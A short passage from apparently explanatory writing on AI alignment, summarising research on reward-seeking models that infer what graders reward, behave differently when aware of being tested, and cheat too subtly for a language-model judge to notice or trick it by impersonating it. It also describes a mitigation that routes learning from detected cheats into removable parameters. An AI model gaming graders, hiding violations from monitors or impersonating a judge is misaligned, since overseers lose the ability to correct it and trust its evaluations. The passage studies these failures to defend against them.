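The usual remedy for a model that has learned the wrong goal is to add training examples in which the wrong goal and the right one lead to different outputs. Højmark and colleagues argue that this may fail against reward-seeking, because a reward-seeker can work out what the grader will reward in each new example and produce it, leaving training nothing to correct. The model may learn only that graders penalise a particular behaviour in a particular setting. As preliminary support, they cite an earlier experiment in which safety training generalised significantly worse when the model was more aware of its graders. Tests of alignment have the same weakness if the model can tell that it is being tested.

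When detection is imperfect, penalties can also encourage undetected violations, because these keep their reward. Hu and colleagues cite models that learned to cheat too subtly for a language-model judge to notice, and even to trick the judge by impersonating it.

One method confines learning from detected cheats to removable parameters. It may work because detected and undetected cheats rely on the same habit. If so, developers would remove much of that habit when they delete those parameters.
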